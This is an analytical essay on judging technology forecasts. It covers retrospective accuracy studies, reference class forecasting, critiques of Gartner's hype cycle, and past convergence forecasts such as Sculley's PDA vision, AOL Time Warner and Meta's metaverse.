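- **Graders know what happened.** One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that the growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. A grader who has lived with the internet can easily choose the reading that fits.
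- **There is no measure of difficulty.** A forecaster can score well by predicting only what everyone expects. Muehlhauser wanted to compare old forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll from the same year, but such polls seldom exist. He did not find the random guesses that Fye and colleagues and Mullins used for comparison convincing.
- **Missed technologies do not count.** Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not look for military technologies that appeared by 2020 without anyone having forecast them.

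Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study, concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from such exercises. That seems right for the exact percentages. The finding that computing forecasts came true more often than others is better supported, because Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all reached it using different forecasts and different rules. Albright suggested that this was because computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. The higher rate applies to a company's claim about computing only if its technology has a similar trend.

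### Are futurists any good?

In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended people who try to look decades ahead in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had asked Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb used only their non-fiction, and the results below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

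| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous group | Success rate if that group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the first of the two rates. He thought Asimov's record was impressive because many of the correct predictions were far from obvious, including one that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. He thought Heinlein's record was bad.

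The software engineer Dan Luu replied that September with a much bleaker assessment. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those who had made enough checkable predictions. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. For Kurzweil, Luu graded the same list of predictions that an admirer had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy.

Luu accused Karnofsky of "rounding up", partly because he left near misses out of the calculation instead of counting them as misses. This is a fair point, but Luu would still leave out the truly ambiguous cases. By that standard each writer's rate lies somewhere between the last two columns, and even the lower figures are well above 10%. Luu also objected that Arb had accepted statements that were hardly predictions, such as one that computers "may well" foster human creativity. Stricter grading would lower the scores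 further, but nobody has regraded the whole set, so the size of the drop is unknown.

Arb may also have marked some correct predictions as incorrect. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. People reached space in 1961, yet Arb marked the prediction as incorrect, which a reader complained about in a comment on a copy of Karnofsky's article. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model regrade predictions from one of Asimov's articles. It gave the same score as Arb's graders for seven of the ten predictions that could be matched. Because the grades differed this much on a single article, a difference of ten percentage points between two futurists means little.

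The two assessments probably differ mostly because they graded different people. Kurzweil and Kaku made bold claims about exponential progress across many fields, and Luu found that they often misunderstood the technologies involved. Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and by that standard a rate near one half is good, while Luu wanted to know whether the futurists' methods deserve trust. They agree that past forecasters were far too confident, which is the point that matters most for a strategy document.

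Luu did find some successful forecasters, including Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft in the 1990s. They predicted in memos that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. Luu credits their detailed technical knowledge, which would seem to favour forecasts from inside a company. But Luu picked these examples from memory, already knowing that they had turned out well. And Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft and had equally good information, saw "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

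### Reference class forecasting

*Reference class forecasting* means starting from a base rate instead of from the details of the case. It grew out of Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 distinction between the *inside view*, in which someone estimates how long a project will take by thinking through its parts, and the *outside view*, in which they look at how similar projects turned out.

Kahneman's example was a team that expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months and took eight years. One member knew that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years, but he had not thought of those teams when he made his own estimate.

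Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps:

1. **Choose the reference class.** It should contain enough past cases to give a stable rate, and the cases should resemble the new one in the ways that matter.
2. **Find out how those cases ended.** For a construction project this means the whole range of cost overruns, and for a yes-or-no forecast it is the share that came true.
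3. **Place the new case within that range.** The forecaster starts from the base rate and moves away from it only for evidence that this case is different.

People tend to move too far in the third step. Lovallo and Kahneman had already described a correction for this in 2003, before Flyvbjerg set out his procedure. A simple version for probabilities is:

adjusted probability = base rate + r × (inside estimate − base rate)

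Here r measures how well inside estimates of this kind have predicted past outcomes. It is 0 if they have had no predictive value, in which case the forecaster keeps the base rate, and 1 if they have been perfect, in which case the forecaster can ignore the base rate.

The first step, choosing a reference class, is the weakest because a person who wants a particular answer can usually find a class that supports it. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes a safeguard that Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong designed for a related method, forecasting by analogy. An administrator defines the case with help from experts who are unbiased or have opposing biases. Preferably at least five experts then list every similar case they can think of before considering how similar each one is. They then rate the similarity and match the outcomes. The administrator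 turns their answers into a forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as using the outcome of the case they rated most similar.

### Two five-year claims

Suppose a company claims in December 2026 that, by the end of 2031, AI software on general sale will run a factory's production schedule for a month without a human planner. It also claims that, by the same date, a humanoid robot on general sale will work factory shifts for a month without human help. The first claim is about computing, and the second is largely about a physical technology. The retrospective studies offer several reference classes for each.

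| Reference class | Base rate for the software | Base rate for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Military forecasts for 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | 87% | 65% |
| Innovations forecast in 1967 (Albright) | about 80% | 50% or less |
| Technology forecasts up to ten years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 38% | 38% |
| Technology forecasts ten or more years ahead (Mullins) | 37% | 37% |
| Three well-known futurists (Luu) | 3–10% | 3–10% |

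The reference class from Fye and colleagues is the only one with the right time horizon, but its scoring rule fits badly. The rule counts a five-year forecast as a success only if the technology appears between the middle of 2030 and the middle of 2033. Software that appeared in 2029 would therefore count as a failure even though the company had been right, and a robot that appeared in early 2033 would count as a success even though the company had been wrong.

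Kott and Perconti judged forecasts by their deadlines, as the company's wording requires. But they gave full credit for a tested prototype and partial credit for part of a system, while the company has promised products on general sale. The success rates they found are therefore probably too high for either of the company's claims. Luu's futurists are a poor comparison because the claims are specific and the company presumably knows its own products. The futurists' record would be more relevant to a vision statement about exponential change.

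The robot's class is unclear. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about robots, like those about computers, were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, but Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about systems with physical effects were less accurate. A humanoid robot fits both descriptions, and its makers will probably stress the software. Narrower classes would change the rates again. Most forecasts of AI capability scored since 2022 predicted slower progress than occurred, which favours the software, and technologies from Gartner's hype cycle would give another figure for both claims.

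Suppose the company's engineers put each claim at 90% and r is 0.2 (an invented value, since few companies publish enough old forecasts to calculate one). With the base rates of Fye and colleagues, the estimate for each claim is 38% + 0.2 × (90% − 38%), or about 48%. With those of Kott and Perconti, the estimate is about 88% for the software and 70% for the robot. The engineers' confidence is the same in every case, so the choice of reference class alone changes the software estimate by 40 percentage points and the robot estimate by 22.

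The range widens further when a convergence forecast needs both products. If the two are independent, their joint probability is about 62% with the military class and 23% with the class from Fye and colleagues. These figures don't account for the difficulty of making the products work together. An assessor should choose the classes before calculating, then publish the result for each defensible class.

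## Do hype cycles give a usable base rate?

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, has published hype cycle charts since 1995. In a *hype cycle*, expectations for a technology peak, collapse and then recover. By 2017 Gartner had over 1,800 profiles of technologies and services across more than 100 charts, which makes the charts look like a useful reference class for convergence forecasts. If most technologies did recover, a company could reasonably treat a slump in robotics or quantum computing as temporary.

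### How the model works

The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in 1995. According to Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies who wrote a short history of the model, Fenn adapted a graph from a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's IT department. He wanted to help readers tell technologies that would fail from those that might not, and he did not assume a technology would recover after its publicity faded.

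*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes the phases in detail. Gartner still uses the same five, though it has renamed the first.

| Phase | What happens | Products and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or launch attracts publicity | Usually only prototypes |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Media attention grows and more suppliers appear | Expensive first-generation products that need customising |
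| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail publicly, interest falls, and suppliers merge or close | Under 5% of the target audience |
| Slope of enlightenment | Users learn where the technology works | Later generations of products; adoption rises towards 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off | About 30% of the target audience and rising |

In the 2003 guide, the vertical axis is visibility and the horizontal axis is maturity. On the web page for Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024), the vertical axis measures expectations and the horizontal axis relates them to the technology's proven value over time. Each technology has its own vertical scale, so one at its peak may get less attention than another in its trough.

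Gartner's analysts agree on a position for each technology using stock market activity, media citations and clients' enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Dozens of them may argue over a single chart, and the final placement is a judgement. Linden and Fenn explain that hype counts for more than maturity in the early phases and for less later on. The curve therefore mostly records publicity on its left side and adoption on its right.

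Each technology also has a label for how long it will take to reach the plateau, from less than two years to more than ten. A separate label marks technologies that will be "obsolete before plateau", according to a SmartData Collective article on the 2012 chart. The label is a market forecast, because the plateau depends on how many customers adopt the technology. It has an event, a threshold and a rough date, which is more than most convergence forecasts have. But the threshold is a share of the "target audience", and Linden and Fenn allow that audience to shrink. A humanoid robot could therefore reach the plateau whether a third of all factories adopted it or only a third of a small group of warehouses.

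Gartner's figures for the length of the whole cycle vary widely. The 2003 guide gives two to four years for "fast-track" technologies, five to eight for normal ones and 10 to 20 for "long-fuse" ones. The page for the 2024 chart describes three to five years as common and notes that some technologies "fall off along the way". Gartner analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that cycles last 10 to 30 years. A range of two to 30 years is too wide to help judge whether a technology will arrive by 2035.

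### Do technologies follow the curve?

Gartner's charts are a poor test of its model, because analysts can place a technology only on the curve. A technology that gained users steadily, with no peak or trough, would still need a position on it. Analysts also try never to move a technology backwards, since that would amount to admitting a mistake, so a technology's progress from left to right is partly a result of how Gartner draws the charts. There are exceptions, such as edge AI (AI that runs on local devices) and cloud AI services, which both moved back on the AI chart between 2023 and 2024.

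The most favourable evidence for the hype cycle model relies on Gartner's own charts, which weakens it. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, calculated six indices from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017, including a ranking and a "technology power" index. Such indices can show which technologies Gartner rated highly, but they are not an independent check on what happened to those technologies. Ten years of charts is also too short a period to follow a slow-developing technology from start to finish.

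Other researchers have been more critical. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's data for the pattern of peak, disappointment and recovery, and found inconsistencies in the reports. They suggested that researchers keep the idea of hype but study it within other models of how technologies develop, without assuming Gartner's curve. In *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and reported flaws in how Gartner gathers information and in its method. They called for a testable mathematical version of the model.

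In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot, and that some fields cope with disappointment better than others. Three cases are too few to give a base rate, but they cast doubt on the idea that every technology follows the same curve.

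The best-known count comes from *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), in which the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's emerging-technology charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." Mullany found more than 200 different technologies, of which over 50, or roughly a quarter, appeared in only one year. Only a handful entered early and then moved through the cycle more or less as predicted. He named cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink.

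Mullany's 2%, or four technologies out of 200, is closer to a measure of how well Gartner predicted than to a success rate, because his four leave out technologies that succeeded. Object-oriented programming, which was on the first chart in 1995, became so common that people stopped noticing it. Speech recognition looked nearly mature on the same chart but took decades longer to become widely used.

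A technology's disappearance from the charts does not mean that it failed. Gartner's analysts introduced a three-year limit for the emerging-technologies chart to make room for new entries, so a technology that needs five to eight years to complete the cycle will leave the chart before it finishes. Linden and Fenn write that a name can also vanish when the technology becomes a feature of other products, splits into several technologies or merges with another, as machine learning and statistical regression did in the 1990s under the name "data mining". Counting the names that disappear will therefore misclassify some of these technologies as failures.

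In August 2024, The Economist's article *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence, from innovation and excitement to despondency and then wide adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough never recover. These figures are rough, and counting renamed or dropped technologies differently could change them. But they are more useful to an assessor than Mullany's, because they separate recovery after a slump from success by any route.

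### The missing failures

The Economist's two estimates together imply that 50 of every 100 technologies enter the trough, if the 20 that complete the cycle are the four in ten that recover from it (20 ÷ 0.4 = 50).

| Path | Technologies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Peak, trough and recovery | 20 |
| Peak, trough and no recovery | 30 |
| Any other path, including steady adoption and early failure | 50 |

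This assumes that both estimates describe the same set of technologies. People later remember the 20 that recovered, because they use them, and mostly forget the 30 that did not. A curve drawn from the first group alone would show every trough ending in recovery, although most did not. Studying only the cases that lasted leads to this error, called *survivorship bias*. Mullany blamed it, along with hindsight, for the popularity of the hype cycle. Gerard quotes him as saying that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

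Gerard complains that supporters of failing technologies treat the curve as a promise that recovery will follow a slump. Supporters of Bitcoin and blockchain have often cited it this way during slumps. But the evidence for recovery is weakest in the trough, because a technology that will recover can look the same there as one that will not.

Gartner acknowledges that technologies fail. Gerard credits a 2018 edition of its guide with admitting this, but Gartner was already using the label "obsolete before plateau" in 2012, and Linden and Fenn's 2003 guide described "extinct" technologies and "ghost" technologies, which basically work but lack customers. However, the curve doesn't show these failures. Linden and Fenn told readers to expect that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, and the only curve in their guide then rises to the plateau.

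### Quantum computing and generative AI on the charts

Quantum computing has moved slowly through the hype cycle. In 2003 Linden and Fenn used it as an example of a long-fuse technology, one that needed advances in basic science and engineering. In 2012 it was still at the trigger stage on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart, with the label "more than ten years". In 2017 it was still climbing towards the peak.

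The 2012 label was right, because quantum computing had not reached mainstream adoption by 2022. But the label has no upper limit, so it would have been equally right if quantum computers had become common in 2023 or if they never did, and it gave an investor little help. The 2003 guide's "one or two decades" would have been more informative because it has an upper limit, which would be 2023 if counted from the guide's publication. But Linden and Fenn wrote only that such technologies "may" take that long, and they did not say when that period began for quantum computing.

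AI has appeared on hype cycle charts under several names. Linden and Fenn called it a "phoenix", a technology that keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment. They noted that some AI methods from the 1980s, such as expert systems (programs that apply rules written by specialists), had shrunk to niche uses but might re-emerge. A phoenix fits the hype cycle only if the analyst starts a new cycle after each disappointment, and with enough new cycles almost any history would fit.

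Generative AI has moved through the hype cycle faster. It had appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report by 2020, according to Fortune (2024). Gartner placed it at the peak in 2023. A later Gartner presentation, *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, placed it past the peak and entering the trough. The presenter attributed the speed partly to the amount of investment.

Other measures do not show a trough. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, describes a study in which generative AI kept growing strongly and venture capital investment in it kept rising, while media attention went up and down. Steady improvement in the products may be the reason, according to the study. Gartner's analysts and the study can both be right, because customers may be disappointed with their returns while investors put in more money and the models get better.

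Gartner's commentary on its 2026 AI chart supports this reading (Gartner, 2026). It reported that concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and worth their cost. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. These figures are easier to check than a position on the curve. If organisations deploy agents as they expect, adoption will pass the 30% threshold for the plateau by late 2028, possibly after many cancelled projects.

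### What an assessor can take from the charts

The most usable number is The Economist's estimate that about 40% of technologies recover after falling into the trough. It applies only to whether a technology that has already disappointed its customers will ever be widely adopted. A forecast with a deadline needs a lower starting point, because some recoveries come after the deadline. If a convergence forecast depends on two such technologies and their recoveries are independent, the starting point for both recovering is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, before adjusting for the deadline or the work of combining them.

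The estimate of one fifth is easier to misuse. It is the share of technologies that complete the whole hype cycle, but others succeed without going through it. Text messaging and instant messaging became popular with little fanfare, according to Linden and Fenn. Gerard notes that smartphones first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment. Using 20% as the chance that a new technology will succeed would leave out all such cases.

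Neither number applies to a capability forecast, such as the claim about a humanoid robot working factory shifts by 2031. Linden and Fenn's 2003 examples of ghost technologies included video on demand, which worked but had too few customers. A forecast that it would work had already come true by then, years before it reached a mass market.

A peak in attention is also weak evidence about capability. Unless peaks are more common among technologies that later work than among those that do not, a peak does not suggest that a technology will work. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of each group has a peak. A technology with a 30% chance of working would then still have a 30% chance after its peak. Attention can help a technology by attracting money and engineers, but an assessor can look at spending and hiring directly.

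Linden and Fenn themselves described the hype cycle as an educational tool and recommended other methods for choosing between technologies. Fosdick's original test is more useful for judging a company's claim. He advised looking for early users who could say from experience that a technology "works, because it worked for us". For the humanoid robot, that would mean finding a factory operator who has used one for some time and can report how often a person had to step in.

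## What became of earlier forecasts of convergence?

Gartner's charts follow technologies one at a time, so they cannot show how often several technologies combine as predicted. Earlier forecasts of convergence are a closer comparison for a company's claim. Three of the four cases below began with forecasts, made in the early 1990s, 2002 and 2021. The fourth, from the 19th-century machine tool industry, is a convergence that apparently no one forecast.

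### Computing, telecoms and media

Companies had tried to merge computing and telephony before the 1990s. IBM, then the world's largest computer company, bought Rolm, a maker of telephone exchanges, and sold it at a loss in 1992. Homer (1992), in *Apple eyes fruits of convergence*, pointed out that the two technologies had merged in some areas. Modems were commonplace and new telephone exchanges were essentially computers, but the expected profits had not followed.

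In January 1992 John Sculley of Apple made a much broader forecast to the consumer electronics industry. In *Remarks By John Sculley, Chairman and CEO, Apple Computer Inc* (1992), he said computing and consumer electronics were on an "inevitable" collision course, with entertainment, communications and publishing converging on them too. He predicted that the industries would meet in a handheld device he called a personal digital assistant, or PDA. Sculley gave more dates than most such forecasters, and his record on them is mixed.

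| Claim in January 1992 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Satellite and cable operators will introduce digital television by 1994 | Right for satellite; cable operators mostly followed later |
| PDAs based on Apple's software will appear in 1993 | Right: Apple released its Newton in August 1993 |
| Almost all new content will be digital by the end of the century | Too early: most film-makers and photographers still used film in 2000 |
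| The first "Knowledge Navigators", assistants with speech and intelligent agents, will reach consumers in the 1990s | Mostly missed: Newton was a far simpler device |

Sculley called the last of these his "dream", so it may be unfair to grade it as a prediction.

His estimates of the money involved are harder to score. In 1993 he was on American television forecasting a new trillion-dollar information industry, according to Black in *Renaissance Manager*. A year later the journalist Bronwyn Fryer credited him with forecasting a $3.5 trillion global communications industry by the end of the century. Her article is in a database of predictions at Elon University.

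The first figure may have described something that already existed. Washington Technology's *Shattering the Myths of Convergence* (1995) reported an estimate that the industries concerned had earned $1 trillion in 1994, about 15% of the US economy. The combined revenues of the older industries would therefore have reached a trillion dollars without any convergence. The second figure has a date but no list of the industries it covers, and people in the business kept widening the meaning of "convergence". Samuel Ginn, a former head of the telephone company Pacific Telesis, told a colloquium of the National Academies that the term had first meant media and telecommunications but had since grown to include set-top boxes, storage, chip-making, games and shops.

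Other industry leaders disagreed with Sculley even about the handheld device. He thought it could be "the mother of all markets", while Andrew Grove, the chairman of the chip-maker Intel, called it a "pipe dream driven by greed" (Gruber, 2017; *“Mother of All Markets” or a “Pipe Dream Driven by Greed”?*, 2017). Both blog posts discuss a 1992 newspaper article by Peter Lewis, who expected executives to start carrying such devices around the middle of the decade. He added that nobody was sure what they would do, cost or look like.

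Apple feared that each company would go its own way and fragment the market, so in July 1992 it brought more than 100 senior executives to the Japanese resort of Hakone. Homer reported that the meeting produced few concrete deals. In the ten years after Newton's release, manufacturers brought out more than 220 PDA models with 44 different processors, and at least five operating systems were still competing in 2003.

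The television side of the forecast failed faster. In October 1993, the telephone company Bell Atlantic and the cable company Tele-Communications Inc. announced a $30 billion merger. Tech Monitor reported that executives at a conference in Washington agreed that convergence had arrived. Sculley, who had just left Apple to run the small wireless company Spectrum, thought the deal might set the pattern for the telecommunications industry, but it collapsed within months.

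After the collapse, Tech Monitor compared prices, which the enthusiasts had not done. A customer who could rent a film for $2.50 was unlikely to pay the price of a two-hour digital telephone call to get one on demand. Charging less for films than for calls would not work for long, because someone would soon find a way to disguise a call as a film. Scott McNealy, the head of Sun Microsystems, said very little would come of the plans unless every set-top box worked on every company's system.

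Hulley's 1994 article, also in the Elon University database, was blunter and dismissed digital convergence as "a crock". He argued that customers ignored the product in trial after trial, even when it was free. He was right about the trials of the time, but enormous numbers of people now watch films on demand. Tech Monitor's forecast, which treated the convergence as certain and doubted only its speed and form, has proved more accurate.

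### AOL and Time Warner

The best-known bet on this convergence was the merger that the internet provider America Online (AOL) and the media company Time Warner announced on 10 January 2000, which they valued at $350 billion. *AOL & Time Warner Will Merge To Create World's First Internet-Age Media* (2000) presents the new company as serving "rapidly converging media platforms". AOL would gain Time Warner's high-speed cable network, and Time Warner would gain AOL's 20 million subscribers and its skill at selling online. AOL's shareholders received 55% of the new company. In the latest annual figures before the deal, AOL accounted for about 15% of the two companies' combined revenue but the larger share of their profit.

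The announcement contains almost no dated predictions. The companies expected to complete the merger by the end of 2000 and did so 11 days late. On completion, the chairman, Steve Case, promised that the merged company would "lead the convergence" of media, entertainment, communications and the internet (AOL Time Warner, 2001). This claim was about one company's success and had no measure or deadline, but the company did badly enough to show that it was wrong.

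AOL Time Warner reported a loss of $98.7 billion for 2002, a corporate record. Its shares had lost about three-quarters of their value in the two years since the merger, according to CNN/Money (2003). Time Warner separated from AOL on 9 December 2009, according to AT&T's *When was AOL separated from Time Warner*. Gerald Levin, who had led Time Warner into the deal, later took responsibility for it. Fortune (2024) reported that he still held all his stock in the company when he died in 2024, so he had backed his forecast with his own money.

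Scientific American's *Convergence of old and new media remained elusive* blamed both AOL and Time Warner for not doing what they had agreed to do. The title is true only of those two companies, because media and the web were already converging elsewhere when they separated. YouTube had opened in 2005, and Netflix had begun streaming in 2007. In the legal cautions at the end of their 2000 announcement, AOL and Time Warner had listed the risk that they would fail to integrate their businesses.

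### The smartphone

Sculley's device eventually arrived when Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and within a few years such phones had replaced many separate devices. The sceptics had been wrong about this too. According to TechRadar's *Ridiculous tech predictions from 1990s business magazines that actually came true*, the columnist Clifford Stoll wrote in 1995 that he did not expect his telephone to merge with his computer.

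In the 1992 speech Sculley also said that, as a rule of thumb, a technology needs about 15 years after its invention to have a chance of commercial success. The iPhone came out in 2007, 15 years after the speech. The match is partly luck, because Sculley counted from the invention, and the parts of a smartphone were invented in many different years. Still, a forecaster who applied the rule to the newest parts would have expected the smartphone well after the 1990s.

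Sculley was least successful at predicting who would profit. Apple became one of the biggest winners, but only after it had abandoned Newton and changed its leadership. Google, whose Android software runs most of the world's other smartphones, did not exist when he spoke. Neither Spectrum nor AOL Time Warner was among the winners. An investor who believed the 1992 forecast and bought shares in the companies at Hakone would have been right about the technology but could still have lost money on many of them.

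### Nano, bio, info and cogno

In 2002 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its editors were Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser for nanotechnology, and William Bainbridge, who worked on information systems there. They predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would merge. According to CNET, they argued that many advances could be achieved within 20 years, which meant by 2022. Four of these advances are specific enough to try to grade.

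| Vision for 2022 | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable sensors that send health alerts | Hit | By 2018 ordinary shoppers could buy a watch that warned of an irregular heartbeat |
| Much more useful robots | Hit on a loose reading | Robots cleaned floors and moved shelves in warehouses, but "much more useful" has no threshold |
| Invulnerable data networks | Miss | Criminals shut down a major US fuel pipeline with ransomware in 2021 |
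| Direct broadband links between brains and machines | Miss | Only small numbers of research volunteers had implants of this kind |

The score is between one and two out of four, roughly in line with retrospective studies of technology forecasts in general. The editors wrote about what *could* be achieved, presumably with enough money and effort. A defender of the report could point to that wording, but reading the forecast that way makes it almost impossible to prove wrong.

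The hits are also doubtful evidence of convergence. A smartwatch combines a small computer, a light sensor and some knowledge of the heart. Its chips could loosely count as nanotechnology because their features measure only nanometres, but chip-makers were already shrinking them for other reasons. The forecast that most needed the four fields to merge, a link between brain and machine, clearly did not come true.

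At the time, The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence* compared the report's "fantastical tone" to a 1950s magazine article about the year 2000. The comparison was fair to the report as a whole, but tone is a poor way to judge individual predictions, since the health sensor probably sounded as fanciful as the rest.

### Meta's metaverse

Facebook changed its name to Meta in October 2021 and announced that it would build a "metaverse", a network of shared virtual spaces for work and play that would combine virtual and augmented reality, social media, games and online commerce. In Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021*, Mark Zuckerberg hoped that "within the next decade" the metaverse would reach a billion people, host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce and support millions of jobs. On an earnings call the same month, he described the billion people as a goal. Blockworks' *Facebook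 CEO* then summarised this goal as something he had "predicted".

The forecast's deadline is October 2031, so in December 2026 it is only about halfway through its term and nobody can grade it yet. Grading it in 2031 will require further rules. "Reach" could mean that a billion people use the metaverse every day or that each has tried it once. The target is far closer if a game on an ordinary phone counts as part of the metaverse than if users need a headset. The commerce figure could be an annual rate or a total for the decade. An annual rate of $200 billion would mean an average of $200 a year from each of the billion users.

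The metaverse's costs are much clearer than its benefits. Zuckerberg told investors in 2021 that the company would spend more than $10 billion on Reality Labs, its metaverse division. When Meta (2022) published its results for 2021, he said it would keep investing in the metaverse. Meta's accounts show that Reality Labs made operating losses of about $10.2 billion in 2021, $13.7 billion in 2022, $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024, a total of nearly $58 billion.

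These losses do not prove the forecast wrong. Zuckerberg planned to sell headsets at or below cost, and his letter mentions the need not to "lose too much money along the way". Reality Labs also develops smart glasses, which may succeed even if virtual worlds do not. But the losses do mean that Meta cannot blame a shortage of money if it misses the target, whereas a shortage of money could still be offered as a reason for the 2002 report's missed forecasts.

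### Machine tools

The term "technological convergence" owes much to Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), a study of the American firms that made machines for cutting and shaping metal. Their customers made guns, sewing machines, bicycles and, later, cars. These products were sold in separate markets, but their makers all needed to drill, mill and grind metal parts precisely. Rosenberg called this growing similarity of production methods technological convergence.

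Machine tool firms carried solutions from one industry to the next. Brown & Sharpe built the universal milling machine in the 1860s to cut the grooves in drills for a musket manufacturer, and makers of many other products soon found uses for it. A sewing machine company could therefore benefit from a solution that a gunmaker had paid for. *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) applied the same analysis to computing, where suppliers also build up knowledge that many industries use.

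Rosenberg described this process about half a century after it happened, so there is no forecast to assess. The process also differs from what most strategy documents predict. The customers' methods converged, but their products and markets stayed separate, so bicycle and arms companies had no need to merge.

### Do markets converge when technologies do?

Gambardella and Torrisi (1998), in *Does Technological Convergence Imply Convergence in Markets?*, examined this question in the electronics industry, where computers, telephone equipment and components had come to rely on much the same technology. They studied the 32 largest US and European electronics firms from 1984 to 1992, using patents as a measure of which technologies a firm worked on, and new subsidiaries, acquisitions and collaborative agreements as a measure of which businesses it was entering.

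Many of the firms concentrated on fewer businesses during the 1980s, without narrowing their range of technologies. If converging technologies had created a single market, the firms should have spread into one another's businesses. Gambardella and Torrisi attributed the narrower focus to "downstream" assets, the things a firm needs to turn a technology into sales, which remained specific to an industry or even to one product. A sales force that knows how to sell exchanges to telephone companies, for example, is little help in selling computers to households, even if the two products contain similar chips. IBM's experience with Rolm fits this explanation.

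The firms that focused on fewer businesses performed better, and so did those with a wider range of technologies. This is a correlation among 32 large firms, and successful firms may have been able to afford more research. The data also exclude start-ups and end before the web reached the public. Still, the result is evidence against the common claim in convergence documents that a company must enter several industries because their technologies are merging. The company may do better to learn the technologies and stay in its own market.

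### What separated the successes from the failures

Three conditions recur in these cases: a component that the technologies share, a common standard, and a buyer who wants the technologies combined.

| Combination | Shared component | Common standard | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive television, 1993–94 | Digital video | None for set-top boxes | Little interest, even in free trials |
| AOL Time Warner | The internet | Yes, and open to every rival | Could get both services without one owner |
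| Smartphone | Chips, screens and batteries | Mobile networks and the internet | Already carried several of the separate devices |
| Metaverse | Headsets and graphics software | Not yet for avatars and virtual goods | Unproven at the scale of the target |
| Machine tools | Metal-cutting machines | Little needed | Factories with metal parts to make |

Both the successes and the failures had a shared component, so having one does not distinguish them. A shared component makes a combination possible and often cheaper, but a company that cites one shows only that the parts could fit together.

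Standards matter most when products from different companies have to work together. Machine tools hardly needed one, since a milling machine in a gun factory never had to work with one in a bicycle factory. In Rev's *Meta (Facebook) Connect 2021 Metaverse Event Transcript* (2021), Zuckerberg says people in the metaverse should be able to take their avatars and digital possessions from one app to another, which would require rival companies to agree on standard formats. Smartphones succeeded with two incompatible operating systems, but both connect to the same networks and web.

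A standard can also hurt a company that hopes to own the result of convergence. Anyone with an internet connection could visit Time Warner's websites, whether or not AOL supplied it. AOL and Time Warner even promised to preserve consumers' choice of internet provider. A more open internet gave a company less reason to own both the network and the films.

The buyer is the most informative of the three conditions and the easiest to misjudge in advance. Sculley warned in 1992 that market research ten years earlier would not have discovered the Macintosh, because most people could not have described such a machine. Asking people whether they want a combination is therefore a weak test. A better one is whether they already pay for the separate parts and use them together, as many did with a phone, a camera and a music player before 2007. By this test, the invented claim about 2035 is stronger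 for AI and robots, which manufacturers already use in the same factories, than for quantum computers, which few manufacturers use.

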